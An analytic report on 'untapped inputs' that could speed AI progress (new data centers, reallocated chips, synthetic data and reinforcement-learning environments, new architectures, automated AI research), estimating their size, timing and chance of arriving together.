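# Untapped AI inputs that might be released together, and how plausible that is

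## What an untapped input is, and what it means for several to be released together

The inputs to progress in artificial intelligence are computing power, data, algorithms and research effort. An untapped input is one that exists, or that developers could obtain quickly, but that nobody yet uses to make AI systems more capable. Examples include idle chips and a published training method that no large developer has adopted. In a release, the obstacle to using such an input goes away and capabilities rise faster than their earlier trend. A joint release is two or more releases within twelve months.

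Four untapped inputs might be released in the coming years. New data centers could add a great deal of computing power. Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning environments (graded tasks on which a model trains by trial and reward) could add training material. New architectures might allow continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment without losing earlier skills. AI systems could also do some or all of the work of improving AI systems, known as automated AI research. A forecast that only extends past trends will underestimate the pace of progress if one of these inputs arrives in bulk, and will underestimate it by more if several do.

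### Inputs and effective compute

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as the combined result of training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms come from human researchers, the AI systems that help them, and the chips on which both run experiments. Developers have to choose whether to use each chip for experiments or for a final training run. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs.

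Effective compute combines computing power and algorithms in a single measure. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as software multiplied by physical compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of computation. A year later it has 400 units, and its new algorithms need only a third as much computation as the old ones to reach any given result. The old algorithms would have needed 1,200 units to match the new model, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. The algorithms contributed a factor of three, which is called their compute-equivalent gain.

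These factors are not far from measured ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and most of the estimates they collect for algorithms are between 3 and 10 times a year. The uncertainty is large. The research institute Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

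Much of the progress that this measure attributes to algorithms may really come from better data, as the Epoch AI essay argues. The measure also assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but some improvements are scale-dependent. In one set of experiments that the essay reviews, the Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount. Davidson's model leaves out data and training environments and assumes that AI advances within the current paradigm, so at least two of the four candidates fall partly or wholly outside it.

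### What separates an untapped input from ordinary growth

The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A data center that opens on schedule is part of that trend, however large it is. But chips that sit idle for lack of electricity could raise capabilities above the trend as soon as they get power.

Methods can also go unused. Until 2022, developers divided their computation between model size and training data in the wrong proportion. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, needed no new hardware. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that it came so late because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

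That case shows how blurred the boundary can be. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, is a similar case. According to Epoch AI's essay, it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A method like that is hardly available before anyone has enough computing power to benefit from it. It seems more accurate to say that computing power was the obstacle, and that the method became an untapped input only once there were enough chips.

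### The several meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI often call an untapped input an overhang, but they mean different things by it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers finish the software. AI Impacts says that many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first. This meaning is mostly about running models rather than training them.

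In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones asked whether developers could already train far more powerful systems than they had but did not realise it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had cost an estimated $5 million in computation. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones thought projects 100 times larger might follow within months.

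By 2023 the word had so many uses that a short forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), advised people to drop it or define it each time. The commonest answer among the friends its author had asked was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this meaning as useless, since with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would do. It prefers another: there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter then proposed a division that separates most of the uses:

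| What is waiting | When the gain becomes available | Nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs with present methods | Now, given the money and the chips | New data centers; more synthetic data and environments |
| Large gains from a method nobody has found | After one or a few insights | New architectures and continual learning |
| Better use of the computation that trained the first human-level AI | After that AI exists and helps to improve its own design | Automated AI research |

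The last column fits only roughly, since automated research, for example, can begin well before human-level AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people actually get from them. That sense is best set aside here, because closing the gap would spread the benefits of existing models and raise the capabilities of new ones only indirectly, for instance through revenue.

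### Five questions for each candidate

Candidates can be as different as a power station and an undiscovered learning algorithm, so we need to ask the same questions about each: does the input already exist, what holds it back, how large is it, how quickly could developers use it, and what sign would show its release?

It can be hard to say whether an untapped input exists. In 2020 there was plainly enough money for a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, but the supply of chips was more limited. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so one project 100 times that size would have taken a whole quarter's supply, and several could not have gone ahead at once.

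Whether there will be a release at all depends on the kind of obstacle. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) discusses whether a legal ceiling on training compute would end suddenly or gradually. If a government repealed it, a court struck it down, or it expired on a fixed date, everything it held back could come into use together. If it rose a little every year, most of the effect would be hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Physical obstacles differ in the same way, since a chip shortage usually eases gradually, while the lack of a grid connection ends as soon as the connection is made. Jones's forecast failed on a different obstacle, the need to persuade the people with the budgets. Nine months later, no public project had come near 100 times GPT-3's computation, and he conceded that persuading them had been much harder than he had thought.

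The size of a release can usually be measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which can be converted into time. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, as in the example above, a release worth a further factor of two equals about three months of ordinary progress, and a factor of ten equals about eleven months. Effective compute can also be converted into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The scaling estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply about 15 points on the index for each tenfold increase. Not every efficiency gain moves the frontier, however. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can cut the cost of reaching a given level by a factor of thirty or more without making it possible to reach a level that no model has reached before.

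How quickly developers could use the input depends on how much they must learn along the way. *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a developer that stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at the old rate and never makes up the lost time. The post places the truth somewhere between the two. A developer would do better at a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations if it had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, and a developer that had paused would also have missed the revenue, data and recruits that better models bring. An unused input can therefore be worth less than its nominal size suggests.

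A release should appear as a departure from a known trend. By Epoch AI's measurement, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Single scores are noisy. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, which is about as much as the frontier gains in four months. A release worth two or three months of progress could easily go unnoticed, so it helps to check several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a combined mathematics index alongside the ECI, as well as the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). The cause of a departure is harder to find than the departure itself, because developers have published little about the computation behind their models since 2024.

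### Joint release and the length of the window

The twelve-month window is a convention, and the number of joint releases depends heavily on it. Suppose all four releases happen within the next five years, on random, independent dates. For *n* such dates spread over *T* years, the chance that no two lie within *w* years of each other is (1 − (*n* − 1)*w*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With four dates, five years and a one-year window, this is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or under 3%, so at least two releases would fall within a year of each other about 97% of the time. With a three-month window, the figure drops to 48%. The chance that all four fall within a single year is below 3%. If only two of the four happen in those five years, the chance that they fall within a year of each other is 36%.

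Two releases in the same year would therefore be weak evidence that one caused the other or that they shared a cause. Such links may well exist, but they need separate evidence. The claim that all four inputs will be released together is far stronger than the claim that at least two will, and people who speak of inputs converging do not always make clear which they mean.

A very short window could miss inputs that were released together, because months can pass between the removal of an obstacle and the first model that benefits from it, and the delay differs from one input to another. A long window hides how quickly people must respond. *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none and then all of it in an instant, and argues that time is most valuable to safety researchers when models are close to being very dangerous.

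Counting inputs also requires care to avoid counting one event twice. Byrnes describes a developer that keeps its chips 60% busy during training. When it buys more chips, the new connections lower that figure to 40%, and clever programming then brings it back to 60%. An observer could record both growth in compute and a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, even though, from outside, the only change is that a larger stock of chips works as well as the smaller one did.

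### Takeoff speed, and the difference between a jump and a change of rate

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from one capability level to a much higher one, and it means little unless both levels are specified. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which much of the debate builds on, measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. An early release of inputs may therefore shorten takeoff by Davidson's definition without shortening it by Bostrom's.

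Davidson treats the length of takeoff as roughly a distance divided by an average speed. In his simplest calculation, which ignores any help from AI, the distance is four orders of magnitude of effective compute and the speed is half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A one-time tenfold gain during takeoff removes one order of magnitude from the distance and shortens takeoff by two years. Doubling the speed from the outset shortens it by four. If the tenfold gain comes before AI reaches the 20% mark, takeoff starts two years sooner but still lasts eight.

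The tenfold gain in this example is a one-time jump, after which capabilities grow at the old rate. The doubling is a change in the growth rate. At least one such change seems to have happened already. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The growth rate changed roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers shifted more of their effort to reinforcement learning, which suggests that these developments caused the change but doesn't prove it.

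A single method whose advantage grows with scale can easily be mistaken for a lasting change in the rate of progress while computation keeps growing. Byrnes imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then keep adding computation until 2025 without changing their algorithms. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the usual statistics would show seven years of algorithmic progress, although the only discovery came at the start. The extra speed fades when computation stops growing.

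A stronger possibility is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human staff or purchased chips, don't grow. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs fixed, the growth rate rises. Below that threshold, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

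The condition can also hold for a while and then fail, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary parts that each use half the computation, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further gains would require progress on the other part.

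## New data centers and computing power not yet used for training

Computing power is the easiest of the four inputs to measure, because a large data center appears in satellite images, permits and company filings well before it opens. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

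The world's AI computing capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but the present rate seems to be lower. Epoch AI reports that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year. At annual growth of 2.6- to 3.3-fold, the total sold would reach 52 to 66 million H100e by the end of 2026. Some of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

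In May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

### From the order to the first large training run

Newly ordered chips can't improve AI capabilities until someone has found a site with power, put up a building, installed cooling, racks and networks, and started a training run. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if no cooling or power equipment is visible by then. Installing the chips takes less time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

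These times vary a lot. xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought a Memphis warehouse for its Colossus 2 site in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts (MW) running six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's records for Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024 and show its first computing capacity due in January 2028.

Projects seem to stall mostly before the chips arrive. Of the eight sites that Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, only the one in Abilene, Texas, had chips running. Customers' contracts allow for delays. For example, Google's deal to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX let Google cancel if SpaceX missed both the 30 September 2026 delivery deadline and a one-month grace period, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

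Training adds a further delay. Leading developers' training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. It argues that longer runs would not be economically worthwhile. A model that trained for nine months at a site opened in November 2027 would not be finished until August 2028, and would be released later still. Developers can use a new site sooner for shorter runs, but a nine-month run would delay the data center's main effect by most of the twelve-month window used here.

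### Are the planned openings steps or a curve?

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data center in November 2026, measured by the power available to its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. Colossus 2 has more computing power than New Carlisle because its chips do more work per watt. The largest planned sites are as follows.

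| Site | Main users | Planned power for chips (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 | 2027 |

Epoch AI says that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

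The record for computing power at a single site rises in steps. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and no site to break that record for fifteen months. A Google site called Goodnight would then reach 2.0 million in October 2027, and a site in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million six weeks later. On that schedule, the record would more than triple between the end of September and the middle of November 2027.

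Even so, the jump would not take the record above its trend. Since August 2024 the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months. If that continued, the record would be about 4.5 million H100e in mid-November 2027, well above the planned 3.5 million. The shortfall in electrical power is larger. Epoch AI finds that the single-site record for power has doubled every ten months, which would take it from 946 MW in June 2026 to about 4,600 MW in May 2028. The largest site planned for that month has less than half as much. The data probably overstate this shortfall, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and construction has not yet started on some sites that will open in 2028.

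Total capacity grows more smoothly than capacity at any one site, because dozens of sites expand at different times and the large developers rent space at many of them. The jumps at individual sites matter most for a training run that has to fit on one site.

The schedules seem to hold over short periods. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about 1 million H100e on 1 November. On 6 November, it put the site at 824 MW, about the power needed for 1 million H100e with the chips used there. Both numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, so this is a weak check.

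Forecasters have also expected growth on this scale for some time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. That path reaches about 51 million at the end of 2026, close to the bottom of the range estimated above. Because this growth was already expected, a release would have to come mostly from computing power that developers could bring into training faster than usual.

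### Chips that are sold but not yet running

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. That leaves 4 to 8 million H100e not yet in use, compared with the about 1.7 million that OpenAI was using.

Most of this unused computing power is in new chips waiting to start running. If the delay stays the same, new chips join the queue as older ones leave it, and running capacity grows at its usual rate. Only a shorter delay would release extra capacity. Cutting the delay from one quarter to zero would have raised running capacity from 16 to 20 million H100e, a one-time gain of 25%. At the growth rate in the earlier example, that equals about one month of progress.

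Long waits for electricity could create a larger reserve of unused chips, but Epoch AI's figures don't show that one exists, because they are based on assumed delays rather than a count of idle chips. Nvidia can also record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any data center receives them, so some of the unused chips may still be in a factory.

### Computing power that other companies use

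A developer can also gain computing power by taking over capacity from someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. Some of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and AI models for fields such as biology and robotics.

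How much a developer could gain from this reserve depends on how many others want it. OpenAI's computing power would have grown roughly four- to sevenfold if it alone had obtained everything outside the five laboratories, but each laboratory's would have grown 2- to 2.6-fold if all five had shared it in proportion to their size. Neither would happen quickly, because current users have contracts and businesses of their own, and prices rise as developers compete. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

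Large transfers do happen, however. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, with about 300,000 H100e. That equals a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal required no new construction and added nothing to the world's capacity, but it moved chips to a developer with leading models. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after two and a half years. This gradual shift explains how the leading developers can grow faster than the industry, but it also means they will eventually run out of computing power to take over from others.

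Chip factories are another reserve. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that factories making chips for phones and other products could switch to AI chips without building new plants. When they wrote, AI took about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most such chips, so AI's share could double fewer than three times. That share has probably grown since then, so part of this reserve may already be in use. Using the rest would take longer than renting a finished data center, because the new chips would still need buildings and power.

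### Moving a developer's own chips into one training run

The fastest option is to reassign chips that a developer already controls, most of which are not used for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, compared with an estimated 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are based on stock-exchange filings and estimates of what it cost to train the models each company had released. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share would be about 12%, or somewhat more.

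These are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations, because failed jobs and waits between trials leave chips less busy than they are in final runs. The rest of the research budget also pays for synthetic data and for models that the developer never releases.

OpenAI makes a convenient example. In 2025 it divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Suppose final runs still took 10% of the research half, and so 5% of the total. If OpenAI put more of its chips on final runs for the same length of time, the computation available to them would grow like this:

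| What OpenAI gives up | Share of all computing on final runs | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1× |
| About a tenth of other research and of customer service | 14.5% | 2.9× |
| Half of other research | 27.5% | 5.5× |
| All other research | 50% | 10× |
| All other research and all customer service | 100% | 20× |

Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 came to about 870,000 H100e. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large run can realistically reach a quarter of that speed. At that rate, those chips would perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in nine months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a tenth as many. By the conversion given earlier, a tenfold larger run corresponds to roughly a year of recent progress on the ECI.

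OpenAI would have had to spread such a run over several sites, since no single site had more than about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This is less of a difficulty now that the largest sites have around a million.

The main drawback would be slower research. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt and Mallen's post guessed, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work about 2.5 times slower. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, halving the computing power for experiments would slow research by about a quarter. Over nine months, if algorithms improve three- to tenfold a year, the developer's algorithms would end up 1.2 to 1.5 times less efficient than they would otherwise have been, but its training run would be 5.5 times larger.

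Developers still spend most of their research computing on other things, even though this trade looks favorable. The guess may well understate what they would lose by moving that computing to one large run. Smaller trials can reveal problems that would make a huge run fail, and better methods benefit every later model rather than just one. Some of the computing in the "other research" row also makes the synthetic data that the final run needs.

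Taking chips from customers would hurt a developer sooner. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity already lagged demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that developers can save computing power in less disruptive ways, such as sending easy questions to smaller models. But a developer that turned many customers away would slow its own later growth, because their revenue pays for future data centers.

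A two- to threefold reallocation therefore seems quite feasible for a developer with a strong reason to make it, such as a new method that works only at large scale. The computing power already exists, and the developer can make the decision alone. A tenfold reallocation would mean stopping nearly all other research for most of a year.

### What could hold up new capacity

Power is hard to replace. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. Land is of little use for such a site without a power connection of that size. Developers have partly avoided the wait for a grid connection in two ways. SpaceX built its Memphis sites off the grid, and Anthropic is spreading one expansion over five sites that already had power connections or were close to getting them.

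Opinions differ on whether financing will limit AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, citing Anthropic's expansion as evidence. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion for the expansion, although Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Broadcom and Google guaranteed parts of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion.

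The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck instead. All three companies rent out AI chips, and they may find it harder to borrow than Google or Anthropic does. The article cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Anthropic case is good evidence about 2026 and 2027, when much of the money is already committed, but weaker evidence about 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which further growth would depend more on borrowing.

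Memory chips are a separate limit, because a factory that switches from phone processors to AI processors does not make the fast memory that AI chips also need. A memory shortage would probably affect running models more than initially training them, so the AI 2027 forecast measures the capacity to run AI research agents by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read stored data. A shortage would also slow reinforcement learning, since a model has to attempt each task many times before it can learn from the results.

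Local opposition and cancellations are likely to matter most for sites where construction has not begun. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion, so many failed proposals never enter its schedules. The data centers listed to open in 2027 and early 2028 are already under construction, and delay is a greater risk for them than cancellation. Permits refused in 2026 and 2027 would mainly reduce capacity from late 2028 onward.

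## Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning environments

A developer with more chips also needs material to train on. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. That text accumulates slowly, but developers can make their own training material in the form of synthetic data and reinforcement-learning (RL) environments.

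### How developers make training material

For example, to make synthetic data from a program with a known bug, a developer has a model write many possible repairs, runs the program's tests on each one, and throws out duplicates and repairs that fail. The developer then trains a model to imitate the remaining repairs. This may be the model that wrote them or a different, often smaller, one.

In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, including the failures. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company's open models, describes the process in detail. Many of Xiaomi's tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each of these, Xiaomi restores the code to its state before someone fixed a bug and gives the model a description of the bug. Tests for the bug must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, while tests of other features must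 pass on both. Xiaomi repeats these checks eight times to remove unstable tests.

The model then attempts the repair 16 times, reading files, editing code and running commands. In the simplest version, an attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and the training signal is that score minus the average score of the 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those from the failures. Xiaomi does this for 1,568 tasks at a time, or about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

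If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi filters out these groups of attempts. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others, so a developer whose models improve needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reasoning training for a time offered gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for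 Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress, from o1 to GPT-5, to RL and other later training of a single pretrained model, GPT-4o.

RL's share seems to have grown since. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a chip-hour cost $2 and the chips ran at the 15% to 35% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, pretraining would have cost $12 million to $28 million, and RL 9% to 21% as much.

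*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on the marketing firm blog Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more computation on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the underlying model. The post claims that the same is now true at the frontier laboratories generally. That claim needs better evidence, because one of the post's examples is DeepSeek-R1, a close relative of the model for which the figure was under 4%. Epoch AI considers the public data on such training too sparse to establish a trend.

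The share matters because it determines how cheaply a developer can expand RL:

| RL computation relative to pretraining | Nearest example | Growth in total training computation if RL grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.3× |
| 15% | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (estimate) | 2.2× |
| 100% | Composer 1.5 (at least) | 5.5× |

In early 2025, a developer could increase the compute it used for reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold with almost no new chips. Developers have probably already used up much of that room for growth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute.

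### How performance grows with RL computation

On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL. The score of a smaller version, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. These are large gains for the money, but two training runs are too few to tell how far the improvement would continue.

Several studies have looked for a general rule. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports training 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Performance followed a power law in the resources used, with a learning efficiency that depended on model size.

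*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives more reason for caution. It found that curves fitted to the early part of training runs closely predicted the rest. But performance leveled off at different ceilings for different RL methods, and a method that looked better with little computation could end up worse with a lot. A developer using a method with a low ceiling would gain little from more chips until it switched methods.

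In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied game-playing agents instead of language models. They compared the agents' scores on the same game levels to give them ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the computation would win about four comparisons in five. The trends held for runs up to 100 times larger than those used to find them. In one game, however, the best model size did not grow steadily with computation, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such laws do not exist for arbitrary environments.

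RL also extracts little information from each attempt. On one of Xiaomi's repair tasks, the model gets a pass or fail only after more than 100,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) argues that RL is inefficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

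Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient as their predecessors on science and mathematics benchmarks, a gain equal to about eleven months of ordinary progress. This is the best available figure for the size of a past release. The gain across all tasks was probably smaller, because these benchmarks have answers that are easy to check.

### Fields with few environments and tasks that are hard to grade

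Programming made up 68% of Xiaomi's RL tasks. Visual design accounted for 13%, general use of software tools for 12%, cybersecurity for 4%, and following long contexts for 3%. If other developers have a similar mix, the largest untapped supply is in fields where someone could build a reliable grader but few people have.

Cybersecurity shows how quickly a good grader can make a field usable for reinforcement learning. The public project OSS-Fuzz has collected tens of thousands of confirmed software flaws. Xiaomi asks a model to find an input that triggers a given flaw, and accepts the input only if the program crashes in the right way and at the right place. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) turns mechanisms whose solutions a computer can already calculate into varied tasks, so the correct answers are available from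 the start.

Office work and design are harder. For office tasks, Xiaomi splits the criteria for a good result into yes-or-no items. Code checks items such as the values in a database, and a language model judges the more open-ended ones. For design, a model first grades each page against basic standards and then compares pages made for the same request. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several checks because its authors don't trust any single measure of design quality. They remove an environment from training if its judge's scores drift away from a separate control measure. They can also adjust the difficulty of their environments, which helps maintain a supply of tasks that the model sometimes fails.

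Xiaomi's models improved on office automation and on the company's own design benchmark during RL. Their training included both kinds of work, so the results show that imperfect graders can be good enough to learn from, but not that practice at programming improves design. Xiaomi did find a narrower kind of transfer, as the models' average success rate rose from about 50% to 66% with three sets of programming tools that they had not used in training.

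How widely skills transfer between fields affects the size of a release. If they transfer widely, environments in a few fields would raise capabilities everywhere; otherwise, developers must build graders for each field, and the gains will arrive at different times. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes reliable grading of their work as the main difficulty in scaling RL for such systems. The evidence so far seems to favor a series of smaller releases.

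### Data progress and algorithmic progress

How much we should expect from better data depends partly on how much data has contributed so far. Forecasters often measure the growth in computing power and attribute the rest of AI progress to algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the rest comes from data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). By his account, their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better, mostly because it was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he counts the switch to RL as a real algorithmic advance. He suggests testing his claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with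 the same amount of computation.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this test. It combined seven training recipes with seven public text datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The 2025 text reduced the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

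This supports Millidge's view for small models. But the largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4's training. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they benefit more from careful data selection. Many improvements to training recipes were also valuable because they kept very large runs stable, which a small experiment can't measure.

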